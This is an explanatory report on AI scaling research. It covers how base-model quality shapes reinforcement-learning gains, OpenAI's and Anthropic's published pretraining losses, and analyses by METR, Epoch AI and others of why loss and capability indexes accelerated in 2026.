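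The base model affects both how well a model performs after reinforcement learning and how fast it improves. A much larger Llama model, with 16 experts, surpassed the final result of Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Their gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same tendency in a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

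Their results also suggest how to divide a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A weak base model gains little from reinforcement learning, so it is best to use nearly all of a small budget for pretraining. As the budget grows, more of it should go to reinforcement learning. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. These models are tiny, and the best share for a large language model could be quite different.

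The ceiling in these formulas limits a model's average success rate, not which problems it can ever solve. A rising curve could therefore reflect either new abilities or more reliable use of existing ones. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts, but after training it solved at most 28% on the first attempt, so it had plenty of room to improve without learning anything new.

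### What would count as a new ability

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. For Yue and colleagues, a problem is within a model's ability if at least one of a realistic number of attempts solves it. They accept that limit because random typing would eventually produce any solution. Yuan and colleagues count a way of combining existing abilities as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. A model that learns to chain functions it already knew has gained a new skill by their definition, but by Yue and colleagues' definition this is true only if the original model would still have failed after hundreds of attempts.

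The two definitions differ most clearly on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and a base model makes each one correctly half of the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already make every one of these decisions, so in that sense training only brought out existing abilities. But a user who ran the base model a thousand times would almost certainly never see it complete the task, so for that user the ability is new. As with the algorithmic advances discussed earlier, the answer depends on whether the base model is given unlimited compute or only as much as someone would actually use.

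The example also shows why reinforcement learning needs a way to get its first successes. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, groups of 16 will almost never contain a right answer to reinforce. Partial credit, shorter tasks or suitable examples in pretraining can provide those first successes. Nearly all the experiments in which reinforcement learning led to solving problems far beyond the base model had some such help, and several of the failed experiments lacked it.

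To show convincingly that training created an ability, researchers would therefore have to report how many attempts they gave the original model and whether anyone checked its reasoning. They should also compare the trained model with ways of eliciting the ability that take less compute, such as a better prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their original models no worked examples, so those models may have been capable of more than even 256 attempts revealed.

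## How did compute and algorithms combine at the leading laboratories from 2022 to 2026?

Most published research on scaling uses small models, because the companies that train the largest ones rarely publish their losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs. On 22 November, Pachocki released the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits to how low the loss may go. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses. Both companies plotted loss against time, though Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Without such a plot, outsiders have to infer how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

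### OpenAI's losses and the abilities tied to them

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own program code. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are well below those in the Chinchilla experiments. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report on the post, lists the abilities that Pachocki ties to each level. The perplexities follow from the losses:

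| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | under 2.2 | models of 2026 | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | a model of 2026 | solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | none yet | new abilities, not specified |

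GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

These steps look small, but Pachocki suggests that a slight fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence when the loss is near its irreducible minimum. Nobody knows that minimum for this code. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed about a fifth of GPT-4's reducible loss if the minimum were 0.2, and more than half if it were 0.65.

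Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on this scale. The objection is sound for the table, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models existed. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 names no specific ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) describes it as an expectation of "further transformative capabilities", and by 杨's account people may not even have tests for what appears there. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called the strong scaling hypothesis unfalsifiable for the same reason. OpenAI's earlier forecast of GPT-4's programming results was much more specific, but it covered only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

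The mathematical discoveries are the most striking entry in the table. According to 杨, OpenAI's researchers watched a model use their internal chat to post answers to questions they had thought about for years. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) infers that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

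These results show that ability kept growing while loss fell, and that it now extends past what the people who wrote the training text knew. They are weaker evidence about what scale contributed, because OpenAI's reasoning models were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their skill in mathematics is only partly a derived capability. To isolate what pretraining contributed, someone would have to give GPT-4's base model the same post-training as GPT-6.2 Astra and see how many of the open problems it could solve. Experiments on smaller models suggest it would do much worse, because a stronger base model learns faster from reinforcement learning and reaches a higher peak performance.

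### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the unreleased one, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of drawing the trend give factors from 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

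Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did about as well as GPT-4.5 had more than a year earlier.

Scaling laws predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable loss shrinks by a fixed percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. If the removable loss starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, for example, it falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the fall to speed up, effective compute has to grow faster than before, unless something about the measurement changed.

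**More compute and delayed research.** gw thinks that public information explains most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so by 2026 it had much more computing power than its models had used. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then enlarged its training runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for one of the largest runs, which outsiders estimate take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

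Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that developers made little progress scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and put their effort into reinforcement learning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and was soon retired by OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 also allows a rough check on how much raw compute could explain. Its loss was 0.876, only 0.034 below GPT-4's. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is a further 0.115 lower, a fall 3.4 times as large. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.034, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed about 2,400 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, an increase OpenAI could hardly have managed in under two years. The estimate is crude, because GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run and GPT-4's loss is a rounded figure. But it would have to be too high by a very large factor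 for compute alone to explain the fall, so better methods or data probably produced much of it. That fits gw's account, in which the delayed research matters as much as the unused computing power.

**Better data.** In experiments on small models, Patel and Han found that newer datasets saved about three times as much compute as newer model recipes. OpenAI has not said what it changed in its training text. If it added more code, loss would fall more on code than on other text. Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's graph because recent models train with more emphasis on code.

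In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a 2026 study from the research group Aether, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with openly released parameters on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the other text well too. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of text was badly misleading, but it doesn't rule out that one company's loss on code fell unusually fast in one year.

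**AI-assisted research.** According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that the field could see an avalanche of fundamental advances as early as 2027. The most detailed evidence on whether AI has already sped up research concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

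METR estimated that 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research came from AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

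research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose that AI assistance has the same effect as four times as many researchers. With the same computing power, research would go 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, research would go four times as fast, and compute would account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Someone who measured only the AI assistance would overestimate its contribution. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

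Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens contain 3% more text on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to 0.878 in the old tokens, and OpenAI's progress in 2023 and 2024 was better than it looks. Correcting for this would make the early part of the curve steeper and the bend less sharp, but it would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

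Some training choices also affect the loss without affecting the finished model. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include how far a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and whether the model trains on additional objectives. If OpenAI changed such settings in 2026, the changes could account for part of the fall. A small sample is less of a problem than it might seem, because all the models predicted the same text, and text that happens to be easy is easy for all of them.

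### Anthropic's losses

The best check on these explanations is another company's record. 机器之心 lists Anthropic's losses along with scores on AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
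| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic also measured its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.25 doesn't mean that Claude predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, says that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Percentage changes are safer to compare than slopes because they don't depend on the units. Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell by 28% from Claude 1 to Anthropic's unreleased model, and by 20% from GPT-4 to OpenAI's unreleased model.

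Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had the same loss as Fable 5, so Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 until then. If the unreleased model is counted, the loss fell at about 0.043 a year over the next seven months, roughly twice as fast. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but that the change is less distinct than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic had kept improving while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

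This supports gw's account of OpenAI. A general cause, such as AI tools that make every researcher more productive, should have sped up both companies by similar amounts. OpenAI's sharp acceleration after a stall looks more like catching up. But Anthropic also sped up, with no known stall in pretraining just before, so something other than delayed research probably contributed too.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to 机器之心, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time, and that many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 320 times what GPT-3 used. Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one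 training run.

These are a company's statements about itself, and they give an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate a compute-equivalent gain from them. They also leave out most of the computing. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic may therefore have used its growing computing power mainly to find better methods, which made the final runs cheap. In that case, the algorithmic progress itself depended on compute, so the two are not really separate causes.

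### Ability also rose while loss stood still

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. The years in which OpenAI's loss hardly moved show how much that can be. The table combines the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 and oaoage report with the scores that Epoch AI publishes on its own index:

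| Model | Loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored about 10 points less. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

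So the same ten-point gain can come from a better base model or from better use of an old one. The finding that base models trained on the same text have similar abilities at the same loss is consistent with this, because it applies only before post-training. But the abilities in Pachocki's table depend on more than loss. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could reason effectively in a chain of thought, but o3 reasoned much better at almost the same loss.

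### How much progress came without a lower loss

Ivanov estimated how much post-training and other improvements contribute in general. The 19 models were all reasoning models with an ECI score and a publicly available base model. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov left out one other model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it was too large for the available machine. A simple formula predicted the scores:

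ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers, and the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c was estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. A model released a year after another with an equally good base model should therefore score about 7 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, the yearly gain is equivalent to nearly tripling effective compute, with no change in loss.

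Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% confidence interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress would have continued if base models had stopped getting better at prediction. The result was the same for code, web text and other material. Restricting the sample, for instance to a single developer, changed the estimate more and widened the error margins, but they still included 52%.

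The remaining half is associated with lower losses, but the study can't show that lower losses caused it. A developer that improves its pretraining often improves other things in the same release, and some of those gains are included in the formula's estimate of the loss's effect. The effects of loss and date are also hard to separate with a sample of 19 models, because both changed together.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, which could differ in either direction. Developers of open-weight models can raise ability without a better base model by training on answers written by stronger closed models, but the leaders can't. On the other hand, all 19 models came out after the switch to reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the largest known gain at a fixed loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's improvement between GPT-4o and o3 came without a lower loss,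 but that share was probably much smaller in 2026, when the loss was falling quickly.

### When abilities sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had become faster since 2023. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that fit past data well but predict badly.

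Three of the four measures of ability tested showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

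The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration they show may not extend to work that is harder to check.

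Epoch AI later estimated that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The companies sped up at different times, and each one's pace roughly doubled once. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025.

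Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. OpenAI gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, jumped by 14 points with o1, and then gained about 14 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and about 23 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second Anthropic rate covers only half a year, and each score has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so Anthropic's change of pace is less certain than OpenAI's.

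nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI tools that help its programmers. OpenAI's came before such tools were much good, and nobody explained it that way. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. This is a good reason to distrust the timing as evidence for AI-assisted research, but reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation either. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the loss of Anthropic's best base models fell from 0.279 to 0.250, so pretraining was improving as well.

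The size of Anthropic's acceleration also depends on the index and on how one draws the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that METR's assessment used Anthropic's index, AECI, and found a recent trend of 29 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI and 162.5 on Epoch AI's index. The two indexes agree to within about two points on OpenAI's models up to o3, so they have diverged for the highest-scoring models, and progress looks faster on AECI. dprkay also found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data well. Such a jump might come from one much better base model, without research as a whole speeding up.

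The loss of OpenAI's models started falling several times faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses a long series of output tokens. Improving either one raises benchmark scores. OpenAI's scores could therefore have risen steadily even if most of its gains came from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and from better prediction in 2026.

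The scores of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 fit this idea, but METR presents it only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. A simpler explanation is also possible, because neither scale has natural units. A fall of 0.1 in loss may correspond to a different number of ECI points at 0.90 than at 0.80, so one curve can bend without the other bending.
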